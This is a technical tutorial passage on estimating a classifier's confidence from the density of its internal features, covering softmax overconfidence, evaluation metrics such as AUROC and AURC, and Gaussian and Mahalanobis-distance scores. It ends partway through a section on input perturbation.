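# Estimating a neural network's confidence from the density of its internal features

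## What a confidence score is for, and why density might supply one

A neural-network classifier gives every input one label from a fixed list, even when the input is a blurred photograph, a photograph of something not on the list, or random noise. A *confidence score* is a number that accompanies each prediction and should be higher when the prediction is more likely to be right. Subramanya, Srinivas and Babu (2017), in *Confidence estimation in Deep Neural networks via density modelling*, describe it as the model's estimate of its own accuracy when no true labels are available.

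People usually use a confidence score by setting a threshold. The system acts on predictions that score above it. For the rest, it passes the decision to a person, asks for another measurement, or does nothing. A clinic that runs a diagnostic classifier wants a doctor to review the doubtful scans, which works only if those are the scans that get low scores.

Most classifiers already provide a rough confidence score, the probability that the output layer assigns to the chosen label. A density-based score instead uses the distribution of the training data's internal features. It is lower when a new input's features fall where training data were sparse.

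### A small classifier, taken apart

The running example is a small network that Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) trained on MNIST in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. MNIST is a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images and 10,000 test images. Each image is 28 pixels by 28, so the input $x$ is a list of 784 brightness values. The network has three layers, all but the last 256 units wide, and it mislabelled 169 of the test images, or 1.69%.

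Such a network has two parts. The *feature extractor* $f$ turns the 784 brightness values into 256 activations, $z = f(x)$, and these activations are the *features*. The output layer then computes one number per digit, a weighted sum of the features plus a constant:

$$l_k = w_k \cdot z + b_k, \qquad k = 0, 1, \dots, 9.$$

These ten numbers are the *logits*. The *softmax* function converts them into positive numbers that sum to one:

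$$p_k = \frac{e^{l_k}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}.$$

Suppose the logit for "4" is 5, the logit for "9" is 3 and the other eight are 0. Their exponentials are about 148.4, 20.1 and 1 for each of the other eight, which add up to about 176.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives softmax outputs of 0.84 for "4", 0.11 for "9" and just under 0.006 for each remaining digit. The network returns "4" with a softmax confidence of 0.84.

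The output layer receives only the features, not the image, so two images with identical features get identical logits, however different they look to a person. Softmax outputs estimate the *class posterior*, the probability of each class given the features. The only classes are the ten digits, so the network can't assign any probability to "not a digit". Softmax outputs can also be high far from any training data. When Hendrycks and Gimpel fed random Gaussian noise to the network, the most probable digit received 91% on average.

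A histogram of one of the 256 features over the 60,000 training images approximates that feature's *probability density* if each bar's height is the share of images in the bin divided by the bin's width. With more data and narrower bins, the histogram's outline approaches the density. The area under the density over an interval is the probability that the feature's value falls in that interval. The height at a single point is not a probability and may exceed one. The same holds for all 256 features together, with volume in place of area. *Feature density* is the estimated density of the training data at a given point in this 256-dimensional space.

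### Inputs on which the network may be wrong

Standard practice is to assume that test inputs come from the same distribution as the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues, 2021) calls this the closed-set assumption. The digit network makes mistakes even when this assumption holds.

Some digits are ambiguous. A hurried 4 with a closed top can also pass for a 9, and two careful people might label it differently. MNIST is curated and has few of these, so *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) introduced Dirty-MNIST, a version with extra digits that have several plausible labels. A network can also misclassify ordinary images. For example, it may classify a legible 7 as a 2 because it fits the data badly around that style of 7. *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices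 for Failure Detection* (Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues, 2022) calls both kinds of error inlier misclassifications.

The inputs may also change after training. Under *covariate shift*, the input looks different but its correct label stays the same, as with blur, sensor noise, heavy JPEG compression, or a medical scan from another hospital's machine. Jaeger and colleagues also count unseen varieties of a known class as covariate shift, such as a breed of ape absent from the training set of a classifier for apes and bears. The correct label is still one of the classes the network can choose, and the network may well choose it.

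With *new-class shift*, the input belongs to none of the classes the network was trained on, so every available answer is wrong. Hendrycks and Gimpel tested the digit network on handwritten characters from other alphabets, printed letters and small greyscale photographs, and it returned a digit each time. New classes can be near the old ones or far from them. For the ape-and-bear classifier, a meerkat is near because it is another animal in the same sort of picture, while a house number is far.

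The last kind of input is *adversarial*, meaning that someone has altered it on purpose. The attacker starts with an image that the network labels correctly and alters it, too slightly for a person to notice, until the label changes. Text can be attacked in the same way. *Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) reproduces a scathing film review that a classifier rates as negative, but changing one "this" to "that" makes the classifier rate it as positive.

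An input is *in-distribution* if it comes from the distribution of the training data and *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it comes from a different one. *OOD detection* means telling these two kinds of input apart. *Failure detection* means telling wrong predictions from right ones, whatever the cause. The two tasks differ because a network can misclassify an in-distribution input, as with the misread 7, and can correctly classify an OOD input, such as a blurred 3 that it still reads as a 3.

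Open-set recognition, novelty detection and anomaly detection are neighbouring fields. In open-set recognition, as Salehi and colleagues define it, a model trains on some of the classes in a dataset and must label examples from those classes and flag the rest. Novelty detection is the case where only one class is known. Anomaly detection allows for a few abnormal examples hidden in the training data.

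### Two sources of uncertainty

Researchers commonly divide uncertainty into *epistemic* uncertainty, which more information could remove, and *aleatoric* uncertainty, which it could not. Hüllermeier and Waegeman illustrate the difference with a coin toss and a question about Swahili. Even the best possible model of a fair coin gives heads a probability of one half, so that uncertainty is aleatoric. Somebody who knows no Swahili might also give a probability of one half to "kichwa" meaning "head" rather than "tail", but this uncertainty is epistemic because a dictionary would settle the question.

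Mukhoti and colleagues define epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty at a single input $x$. Epistemic uncertainty is high when the training data contained nothing like $x$, and it falls once $x$ is added to the training set and the model is updated. Aleatoric uncertainty is high when labelling $x$ repeatedly would give different labels, and more data does not lower it. They add that aleatoric uncertainty only makes sense in-distribution, because it depends on $p(y \mid x) = p(x, y)/p(x)$, which is undefined where $p(x)$ is zero.

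The boundary between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the setting. Hüllermeier and Waegeman give an example in which two classes overlap when only one quantity is measured, so points in the overlap are aleatorically uncertain. Measuring a second quantity separates the classes and removes that uncertainty, but the larger model needs more data to fit, which raises the epistemic uncertainty. *Sources of Uncertainty in Supervised Machine Learning* (2023) makes the related point that what is reducible depends heavily on what one counts as knowledge. Usage also varies between fields. *Machine Learning* (2025), which compares the habits of physicists and machine-learning researchers, notes that the latter usually use "epistemic" to mean the uncertainty in a model's parameters after training.

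The two terms are clear enough to use if we hold the pixels, the ten classes and the network design fixed. The 4 that might be a 9 is a case of aleatoric uncertainty. A letter from another alphabet is a case of epistemic uncertainty, and the misread 7 probably is too, since training on more sevens in that style would likely fix the error.

### Measuring how good a score is

*Failure AUROC* is the chance that a randomly chosen right prediction from a test set has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with a tie counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation. AUROC stands for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which plots the true-positive rate against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves. That area equals the chance just described. *OOD AUROC* is the same calculation applied to a random in-distribution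 input and a random OOD one, and gives the chance that the in-distribution input scores higher.

Hendrycks and Gimpel used the top softmax output as the score and measured a failure AUROC of 0.97 for the digit network. The OOD AUROC was 0.96 against handwritten characters, 0.85 against printed letters and 0.90 against Gaussian noise. The AUROC for noise could reach 0.90 despite an average confidence of 91% on the same noise, because AUROC depends only on the order of the scores and genuine digits mostly scored even higher.

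AUROC also ignores how rare errors are, so Hendrycks and Gimpel computed the area under the precision-recall curve too. Precision is the share of flagged predictions that are errors. For errors on the digits, the area was 0.48. Guessing would give 0.017, so the score is informative, but somebody planning to review the flagged images by hand might expect much better from an AUROC of 0.97.

The *false-positive rate at 95% true-positive rate* is the share of out-of-distribution inputs that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of in-distribution inputs. A lower rate is better. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017) reported that its detector, ODIN, cut this rate from 34.7% to 4.3%.

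Someone who means to refuse some predictions has a more practical question: how many errors remain among those the system accepts? *Coverage* is the share of predictions accepted. *Risk* is the error rate among them or, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) defines it more generally, the expected loss on accepted inputs divided by coverage. Lowering the threshold raises coverage and traces out the *risk-coverage curve*, and AURC is the area under it. Take five predictions, sorted by score:

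| Score | Outcome | Coverage if this is the last one accepted | Errors among accepted | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | right | 0.2 | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| 0.8 | right | 0.4 | 0 of 2 | 0 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 0.6 | 1 of 3 | 0.333 |
| 0.6 | right | 0.8 | 1 of 4 | 0.250 |
| 0.3 | wrong | 1.0 | 2 of 5 | 0.400 |

Three right predictions and two wrong ones make six pairs. The right prediction has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 against 0.7, so the failure AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. The mean of the five risks is 0.983/5, or about 0.197. *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* (2021) computes AURC this way, as an average over equally spaced coverage levels. Jaeger and colleagues join the points with straight lines and measure the area beneath, which gives 0.157 for the same five predictions. AURC figures from different papers are therefore comparable only if the papers use the same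 convention.

The value 0.197 lies between the results for random and perfect orderings. Rejecting predictions in random order gives, on average, a risk equal to the overall error rate, here 0.4, at every coverage level. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) uses this baseline for identifying molecules from mass spectra. A perfect ordering, with both errors ranked last, gives 0.13. It cannot reach zero because at full coverage the system accepts the errors too.

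A score's excess AURC, 0.067 in this example, is the gap between its AURC and that of a perfect score. It is meant to remove the effect of the classifier's accuracy. *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024) points to several studies in which it fails to do so, and also objects to averaging risk over thresholds at all.

Jaeger and colleagues recommend plain AURC because it takes accuracy into account. If we add a sixth prediction to the table, a wrong one with a score of 0.1, the failure AUROC rises from 5/6 to 8/9 because the new error scores below every correct prediction. AURC worsens, rising from 0.197 to 0.247. A method that changes how the network trains can add easy errors like this one, and those errors would make it look better if it were judged by failure AUROC alone.

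The choice of labels matters as much as the choice of formula. Suppose the last two images in the table, with scores 0.6 and 0.3, were a blurred digit and a letter, and the other three were ordinary digits. Every in-distribution image then scores higher than every OOD image, so the OOD AUROC is 1, while the failure AUROC is still 5/6. In the benchmark by Jaeger and colleagues, too, scores that did well on distant new classes often did worse on other kinds of errors.

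*Calibration* is a separate matter from ranking. A calibrated score of 0.8 means that predictions with that score are right 80% of the time. The *expected calibration error* sorts $n$ predictions into bins by score, compares the share that were right with the average score in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the number $n_b$ in each bin:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\text{share right in } b - \text{mean score in } b\bigr|.$$

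The calibration error depends on the number of bins. For the five predictions in the table, a single bin gives |0.60 − 0.66| = 0.06, while five bins with one prediction each give 0.34. Scoring every prediction 0.6 would give an error of zero, because three of the five were right, but it would not rank the predictions. Dividing all the original scores by ten would ruin the calibration but leave AUROC and AURC unchanged. A feature density is not limited to values between zero and one, so it must be converted into a probability before its calibration can be measured, though it can rank predictions without that conversion.

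### The argument for density

Hüllermeier and Waegeman explain why the density of the training data can act as a proxy for epistemic uncertainty. A flexible model such as a neural network assumes little about the overall shape of the boundary between classes, so it learns mostly local information about where examples of each class occur. Aleatoric uncertainty arises where the regions occupied by two classes overlap. In a region with no examples, many boundaries fit the training data equally well but give different labels to the same point. Epistemic uncertainty is therefore high where the density of the training data is low.

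Density also behaves as the definition of epistemic uncertainty requires. Adding an unfamiliar input to the training data raises the density at that point. Mukhoti and colleagues found that feature density rose as they trained networks on larger portions of Dirty-MNIST. Softmax entropy, which measures how evenly the softmax outputs are spread over the classes, stayed roughly constant, as a measure of aleatoric uncertainty should. *probly* (2026) still describes their method in these terms, with the negative logarithm of feature density for epistemic uncertainty and softmax entropy for aleatoric uncertainty.

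Density is modelled on features rather than raw pixels because distance between pixels is a poor measure of resemblance. Moving a digit one pixel to the left changes many of its 784 brightness values, though the digit is the same. Salehi and colleagues note the opposite case, in which a sample lies close to the others in pixel space but far from them in a learned representation. Subramanya and colleagues describe geometrically what a feature-based density score should achieve. A score based on distance from a decision boundary keeps growing as a point moves away from all the data, whereas one based on closeness to each class's training examples falls off in every direction.

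The method trains the classifier as usual, then runs the training images through it once more, records their features, and fits a density model $q(z)$ to them. For a new image, it computes the features $z$, takes the label from the output layer, and reports $\log q(z)$ as the confidence score. If the score falls below the threshold, it withholds the label.

For this score to pick out mistakes, four things have to hold.

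1. **The features keep what tells unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones.** If the extractor maps a letter onto the same 256 numbers as some ordinary digit, a failure known as *feature collapse*, no density model applied afterwards can tell them apart.
2. **The density of the features can be estimated from the training data.** A histogram with only two bins per feature would have $2^{256}$ cells, about $10^{77}$, for 60,000 images. The density model must therefore assume something about the shape of the data, for instance that each class forms a single bell-shaped cloud.
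3. **Low density marks unfamiliar inputs.** Inputs unlike the training data must land where $q(z)$ is low, and new inputs from the training distribution must land where it is higher.
4. **Unfamiliar inputs are those the network gets wrong.** This has to hold in both directions, with most unfamiliar inputs leading to errors and most errors coming from unfamiliar inputs.

The first three premises let feature density serve as an OOD detector. With the fourth, it also serves as a confidence score, so a low density is a reason to distrust the label.

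## Class probability and feature density are different quantities

Subramanya and colleagues proposed replacing softmax confidence with a score based on density. They fitted densities to the training data, but their final score is still a class probability, which can be close to one even where the feature density is practically zero.

### Why softmax confidence grows with scale

Their case against softmax rests on a lemma: multiplying all the logits by the same number $k > 1$ raises the largest softmax output. To see why, divide the top and bottom of the softmax formula by $e^{l_i}$, where $l_i$ is the largest logit:

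$$p_i = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{j \neq i} e^{-(l_i - l_j)}}.$$

The largest softmax probability, $p_i$, depends only on the gaps between the largest logit and the others. Multiplying the logits by $k > 1$ multiplies every gap by $k$, so the exponentials shrink and $p_i$ rises, unless all the logits are equal. For the digit with logits of 5, 3 and eight zeros, doubling the logits raises the softmax confidence for "4" from 0.84 to 0.98.

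Subramanya and colleagues argue that brightening an image scales up a network's logits and so raises its confidence. They illustrate this with VGG-16, which classifies photographs into the 1,000 ImageNet categories. Its softmax confidence for one photograph was 0.92. Multiplying the pixel values by 0.7 lowered it to 0.88, and multiplying them by 1.3 raised it to 0.97.

Multiplying a network's inputs by $k$ multiplies its logits by exactly $k$ only if the network has no bias terms. In each layer, the weighted sums scale with the inputs, but the added constants, the biases, stay the same. With biases, scaling up the input can even lower confidence. Suppose a network has a single input $x$ and two classes, with logits 2 and $x$. At $x = 1$, the first class has a probability of 0.73. Doubling $x$ makes the logits equal, and confidence drops to 0.5. By $x = 10$, however, the second class has a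 probability of 0.9997.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved that confidence approaches 1 as an input moves farther out in almost any direction, even when the network has biases. Their proof covers networks whose only nonlinear parts are ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, and max-pooling. Such a network divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within each region every logit is a weighted sum of the inputs plus a constant.

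Now multiply an input $x$ by a growing factor $\alpha$, so that it moves outwards along a straight line. The regions are convex, so the line can't leave one and later return to it. There are finitely many regions, so the line must eventually stay in one of them for good. In that last region the logit of class $k$ is

$$l_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k.$$

The gap between two classes' logits therefore grows in proportion to $\alpha$, while the constants $a_k$ stay fixed, so the softmax output of the class with the largest $v_k \cdot x$ approaches 1. The proof requires the weights $v_k$ to differ between classes in that region, which Hein and colleagues consider a very weak condition.

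Dividing all the logits by a constant, called the *temperature*, is a common way to reduce overconfidence. This can't remove the problem, because a gap between logits that grows without limit still does so after the division. Hein and colleagues contrast ReLU networks with radial basis function networks, whose logits are sums of terms that shrink with distance from each training example. Far from all the examples, these logits approach zero, and every class gets nearly the same probability.

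The theorem is about unbounded inputs, but pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. Hein and colleagues therefore took images of random noise and scaled each one until the network was 99.9% confident. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Most of the scaled images had pixel values outside the valid range. After the researchers brought these values back into range, confidence was still above 95% for 98.7% of the images on the MNIST network and 99.9% of those on the CIFAR-10 network.

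### One Gaussian per class

Subramanya and colleagues measure how close an input lies to each class's training examples, using the logits as the feature vector $z$. The number of features $d$ therefore equals the number of classes.

1. After ordinary training, record the logits of the training images.
2. For each class $y$, compute the mean $\mu_{yj}$ and variance $\sigma_{yj}^2$ of each logit $j$ over the training images of that class. These define a Gaussian with a *diagonal covariance*, meaning that it ignores correlations between logits:

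$$q(z \mid y) = \prod_{j=1}^{d} \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi\sigma_{yj}^2}} \exp\!\left(-\frac{(z_j-\mu_{yj})^2}{2\sigma_{yj}^2}\right).$$

3. Multiply all the variances by $d$.
4. For a new image, take the label from the largest logit, as before. Compute the density under every class and convert these densities into class probabilities with Bayes' rule, where $P(y)$ is the share of class $y$ in the training data:

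$$P(y \mid z) = \frac{q(z \mid y)\,P(y)}{\sum_c q(z \mid c)\,P(c)}.$$

Subramanya and colleagues include the third step because nearly all the mass of a high-dimensional Gaussian lies in a thin shell far from its centre, where densities are extremely small. They wanted densities that were larger and varied more from point to point.

They tested the score on MNIST and ImageNet by distorting images and checking whether confidence fell. As they added Gaussian noise, their score fell steadily on both datasets, while softmax confidence did not. With JPEG compression, both scores fell as image quality dropped. Blur lowered their score on MNIST, but on ImageNet it did no better than softmax. They suggest this is because densities are hard to estimate in many dimensions. For ImageNet, the method fits 1,000 Gaussians, each with 1,000 means and 1,000 variances, for a total of two million numbers.

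They also made an adversarial version of every image in the ImageNet validation set and counted how often the adversarial version received higher confidence than the original. This happened for 5,795 of the 50,000 images (about 12%) with softmax and 2,214 (about 4%) with their score.

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that the score separates right predictions from wrong ones. A score that tracked only image noise would also fall steadily as noise increased, even on images the network still classified correctly. The adversarial count compares each altered image only with its original, but a threshold has to work across images, and an altered image can score lower than its original but higher than many ordinary ones. Subramanya and colleagues report no failure AUROC or risk-coverage curve, and they don't compare their probabilities with observed accuracy.

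### What Bayes' rule divides out

The method's last step has a more basic problem. Bayes' rule divides by the feature density, $q(z) = \sum_c q(z \mid c)P(c)$, which removes the information about whether training data lay near $z$. If the density at $z$ were a million times smaller under every class, the class probabilities would be the same.

When the classes share a covariance matrix $\Sigma$, the result is no different in form from softmax. The logarithm of a Gaussian density is, apart from a constant that all the classes share,

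$$-\tfrac{1}{2}(z-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c) = -\tfrac{1}{2}z^\top\Sigma^{-1}z + \mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}z - \tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c.$$

The first term on the right doesn't depend on the class, so it cancels between the top and bottom of Bayes' rule. What remains is

$$P(c \mid z) = \frac{e^{w_c\cdot z+b_c}}{\sum_k e^{w_k\cdot z+b_k}}, \qquad w_c=\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c,\quad b_c=-\tfrac{1}{2}\mu_c^\top\Sigma^{-1}\mu_c+\log P(c).$$

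This is exactly a softmax output layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018) give the derivation in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*. They use it to argue that a softmax classifier's features may be roughly Gaussian, then base their score on the density, through the Mahalanobis distance, without dividing by $q(z)$.

Gaussian classes with a shared covariance imply softmax probabilities, but the converse is false. Any feature density $q(z)$ can be combined with the same class probabilities $P(y \mid z)$ to give a joint distribution $q(y,z) = P(y \mid z)\,q(z)$. We therefore can't determine how common or rare the features are from the softmax outputs alone.

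An example with one feature, $z$, shows how much the two quantities can differ. Suppose two equally common classes have Gaussian feature distributions with means of −2 and 2 and a variance of 1. Given $z$, the probability of the class with mean 2 is $1/(1+e^{-4z})$, while the feature density $q(z)$ is the average of the two Gaussian densities.

| Feature value $z$ | Probability of the likelier class | $\log q(z)$ |
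|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −2.9 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | −1.6 |
| 4 | 0.9999999 | −3.6 |
| 20 | practically 1 | −163.6 |

At $z = 20$ the density is about $10^{70}$ times lower than at $z = 2$, yet the class probability is the highest in the table. This point is 18 standard deviations from the nearest mean, and nothing in the training data supports a label there.

Density has the opposite weakness in this example. It detects unfamiliar points but not ambiguous ones, which class probability does detect. At $z = 0$ the two classes are equally likely, so half the predictions there are wrong. At $z = 4$ the prediction is almost certainly right, but the density is lower than at 0 because the point lies towards the edge of its class. A density threshold that rejected the ambiguous points at 0 would therefore also reject the clear ones at 4.

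Subramanya and colleagues use Gaussians whose variances differ between classes, so the quadratic terms don't cancel completely. This changes the class probabilities far from both classes, but not in a dependable way. Suppose the class at −2 has a variance of 4 instead of 1. Its density then falls off more slowly, and beyond about $z = 6.3$ it exceeds that of the class at 2. At $z = 20$, Bayes' rule gives the class at −2 a probability of practically 1, even though the class at 2 is closer. In general, the class with the largest variance in a given direction has the highest probability far out in that direction.

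Their method takes its label from the largest logit, so its confidence far from the data is close to 1 if that label is the widest class and close to 0 otherwise. This may partly explain why their score fell under heavy noise when softmax did not. Their experiments don't test this explanation, and a score that works for this reason would fail on any strange input that received the widest class's label.

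Multiplying the variances by $d$ doesn't restore the density either. The posterior depends on the log ratio between the densities of two classes $a$ and $b$:

$$\log\frac{q(z\mid a)}{q(z\mid b)} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left[\frac{(z_j-\mu_{bj})^2}{\sigma_{bj}^2}-\frac{(z_j-\mu_{aj})^2}{\sigma_{aj}^2}\right]+\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\log\frac{\sigma_{bj}^2}{\sigma_{aj}^2}.$$

Multiplying every variance by $d$ divides the first sum by $d$ and leaves the second unchanged. With 1,000 logits, many small differences can add up to an enormous ratio and push the posterior to almost exactly 0 or 1. Dividing by $d$ makes the posterior less extreme, much like a softmax temperature. It is exactly a temperature of $d$ when the classes share their variances and are equally common. In the example with equal variances, a temperature of 10 would lower the probability at $z = 2$ from 0.9997 to 0.69, but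 the probability at $z = 20$ would still be 0.9997.

The simplest repair is to report $\log q(z)$ itself, which the method has to compute anyway before it can apply Bayes' rule. Another is to add an "unknown" class with its own density $q_0(z)$ and an assumed share $\pi_0$ of the inputs:

$$P(\text{unknown}\mid z)=\frac{\pi_0\,q_0(z)}{\pi_0\,q_0(z)+(1-\pi_0)\,q(z)}.$$

Suppose 1% of inputs are unknown and are spread evenly between −50 and 50. In the example with equal variances, the probability of "unknown" is then about 0.0005 at $z = 2$ and practically 1 at $z = 20$. As long as $q_0$, the density of the unknown inputs, is constant, ranking inputs by this probability is the same as ranking them by density. But nobody knows how common the unknown inputs are or where they will fall. Mahdavi and Carvalho (2021) similarly say in *A Survey on Open Set Recognition* that Bayes' rule can't cover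 unknown classes unless we assume their probabilities.

### Two other scores from the same period

*Towards Open Set Deep Networks* (Bendale and Boult, 2015) had already added an unknown class to a network's output. For each known class, its method, OpenMax, averages the logit vectors of the training images that the network classified correctly. It then fits a Weibull distribution, a standard model for extreme values, to the largest distances between those vectors and their average. The fitted distributions give the probability that a new image is an outlier from each of its highest-scoring classes. OpenMax lowers the logits of those classes according to these probabilities and gives the amount it removed to the unknown class. The known classes' probabilities therefore no longer have to sum to one, and the distance from the training data affects the output.

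Bendale and Boult tested OpenMax on 50,000 ordinary ImageNet images, 15,000 images from categories absent from training, and 15,000 "fooling" images, which people can't recognise but networks label with near certainty. OpenMax handled 3,450 more of these 80,000 images correctly than softmax with its best threshold. It was weaker on unknown classes close to a known one. For example, an unfamiliar shark species may produce logits too similar to those of a known shark for OpenMax to reject it.

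The score that Mandelbaum and Weinshall (2017) proposed in *Distance-based Confidence Score for Neural Network Classifiers* uses the features just before the output layer. It finds the $k$ training examples whose features $z_j$ are nearest to those of the new input, and calculates how much of the nearby weight belongs to the predicted class $\hat y$:

$$D(x)=\frac{\sum_{j:\,y_j=\hat y} e^{-\lVert z-z_j\rVert}}{\sum_{j=1}^{k} e^{-\lVert z-z_j\rVert}}.$$

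Mandelbaum and Weinshall describe this score as based on local density, but it is also a ratio. If all $k$ neighbours belong to the predicted class, the score is 1 however far away they are. Adding the same amount to every distance also leaves the score unchanged.

They compared it with softmax entropy on CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes), STL-10 (photographs in ten classes) and SVHN (photographs of house numbers). They trained each network in three ways: as usual, with an extra loss term that pulls examples of the same class together and pushes different classes apart, and with adversarial examples. The table gives the failure AUROC.

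| Training | CIFAR-100, entropy | CIFAR-100, distance | STL-10, entropy | STL-10, distance | SVHN, entropy | SVHN, distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.833 | 0.789 | 0.806 | 0.798 | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Extra distance loss | 0.837 | 0.853 | 0.786 | 0.824 | 0.907 | 0.925 |
| Adversarial | 0.851 | 0.843 | 0.816 | 0.863 | 0.918 | 0.925 |

The training method mattered at least as much as the choice of score. On ordinarily trained networks, the distance score was worse than entropy on two datasets and equal on the third, but it was better on all three when training had explicitly arranged the features by distance. The pattern was the same for detecting new classes. With STL-10 as the known data and SVHN as the new data, the distance score had an OOD AUROC of 0.798 against 0.810 for entropy after ordinary training, and 0.901 against 0.870 after adversarial training.

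Density scores have not been reliable against attackers who know about them. Tramèr (2021), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, gives a general reason to doubt claims that a detector has solved this problem.

### Fitting the density and the class probabilities

One mixture of Gaussians supplies both quantities: $q(z)$ as the density and Bayes' rule for the class probabilities. But Mukhoti and colleagues proved that the mixture that best fits the density is generally not the one with the best class probabilities. They call this an *objective mismatch*. It follows from splitting the log probability of a labelled example into two parts:

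$$\log q(y,z)=\log q(y\mid z)+\log q(z).$$

The first part on the right measures how well the model predicts the label from the features, and the second measures how well it describes the features. *Gaussian discriminant analysis* computes each class's mean and covariance from its training examples, which maximises the average of the left-hand side. At that maximum, the slope of the total is zero, so the slopes of the two parts are equal and opposite. Unless both slopes are zero, some small change in the Gaussians would improve the class probabilities and worsen the density estimate, and the reverse change would do the opposite.

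Mukhoti and colleagues illustrated this with points in a plane, drawn from three Gaussian classes with 4% label noise. They fitted three Gaussians to the points in three ways and measured the average negative log probability of the labels and of the features (lower is better for both).

| What the fit optimises | Loss on labels given features | Loss on feature density |
|---|---|---|
| Class probabilities | 0.179 | 5.300 |
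| Labels and features together | 0.217 | 4.758 |
| Feature density | not applicable | 4.707 |

The wrong labels make the two aims conflict. The Gaussians have to overlap to give a point in one cloud some chance of carrying another class's label, but the points form compact clouds, which wide, overlapping Gaussians describe badly. Discriminant analysis fits the clouds closely, so it is overconfident. For one point that the label noise made ambiguous, it gave almost no uncertainty about the class, while the Gaussians fitted for class probabilities gave a lot.

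The two aims agree when the classes are perfectly separated in feature space, which is rare with noisy or ambiguous data. Otherwise, they conflict if the model has only one Gaussian per class. Mukhoti and colleagues point out that a model with a very narrow Gaussian around every training example can satisfy both aims on the training data, although such a model largely memorises the examples. Their own method, Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, fits one Gaussian per class and avoids the conflict by using softmax for the class probabilities and the Gaussians only for the density.

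## Gaussian models of features and the Mahalanobis distance

Lee and colleagues introduced the best-known density score in 2018. Like Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, it fits one Gaussian per class, but the classes share a covariance matrix, so the score reduces to a distance.

### From a Gaussian to a distance

Let $z_i$ be the features of training image $i$ and $y_i$ its label. Class $c$ has $N_c$ training images out of a total of $N$. The method needs the mean of each class and one covariance matrix:

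$$\mu_c=\frac{1}{N_c}\sum_{i:\,y_i=c} z_i,\qquad \Sigma=\frac{1}{N}\sum_c\sum_{i:\,y_i=c}(z_i-\mu_c)(z_i-\mu_c)^\top.$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ pools every image's deviation from its own class's mean. Its diagonal holds the variance of each feature within the classes, and the other entries show how pairs of features vary together. Sharing one matrix across all classes greatly reduces the data needed to estimate it. With 1,024 features, a covariance matrix has 524,800 distinct entries. On ImageNet, a separate matrix for each class would have to be estimated from only about 1,280 training images, while the shared matrix can be estimated from all 1.28 million.

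The confidence score is the negative squared distance to the nearest class mean:

$$M(x)=-\min_c D_c^2(z),\qquad D_c^2(z)=(z-\mu_c)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(z-\mu_c).$$

$D_c$ is the *Mahalanobis distance*, which measures distance in units of the data's own spread in each direction. It is the only part of the Gaussian log density that varies from one input to another:

$$\log q(z\mid c)=-\tfrac12 D_c^2(z)-\tfrac12\log\det\Sigma-\tfrac{d}{2}\log 2\pi.$$

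The last two terms are the same for every input and every class, so ranking inputs by $M$ gives the same order as ranking them by their density under the nearest class. If each class had its own covariance, the determinant would differ between classes and the score would have to include it.

The score also leaves out the other classes' contributions to the feature density $q(z)$. For $C$ equally common classes, $\log q(z)$ is at most $\log q(z \mid c)$ for the nearest class $c$, and at least that value minus $\log C$. With ten classes, leaving out the others is equivalent to changing the squared distance by at most $2\log 10 \approx 4.6$. This is small when there are several hundred features, because the average squared distance of a Gaussian class's members from their mean equals the number of features.

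In a class with its mean at the origin and two uncorrelated features with variances 4 and 0.25, the points (2, 0) and (0, 2) are equally far from the mean in ordinary distance, but their squared Mahalanobis distances are $2^2/4=1$ and $2^2/0.25=16$. If the class is Gaussian, 61% of its members are farther out than the first point by this measure, and about 0.03% are farther out than the second.

To test the Gaussian assumption, Lee and colleagues assigned each test image to the class with the nearest mean in Mahalanobis distance. This classifier was about as accurate as the softmax layer on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN. This is limited evidence for the assumption, because a model can classify well even if its estimate of the feature density is wrong.

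### Input perturbation and layer weights

Lee and colleagues added two techniques to the bare score and measured the effect of each on a ResNet, a common type of image network, trained on CIFAR-10. They used house numbers from SVHN as OOD data and a threshold that accepts 95% of the CIFAR-10 test images.

| Score | OOD images detected | OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence | 32.5% | 0.899 |
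| ODIN | 86.6% | 0.967 |
| Mahalanobis, bare | 54.5% | 0.939 |
| with input perturbation | 92.3% | 0.983 |
| with layer combination | 91.5% | 0.984 |
| with both | 96.4% | 0.991 |

*Input perturbation* changes the image slightly before scoring it. For each pixel, the method computes whether a small increase in brightness would raise or lower the score, then moves the pixel by a fixed amount $\varepsilon$ in the direction that raises it:

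$$\hat x = x+\varepsilon\,\operatorname{sign}\bigl(\nabla_x M(x)\bigr).$$

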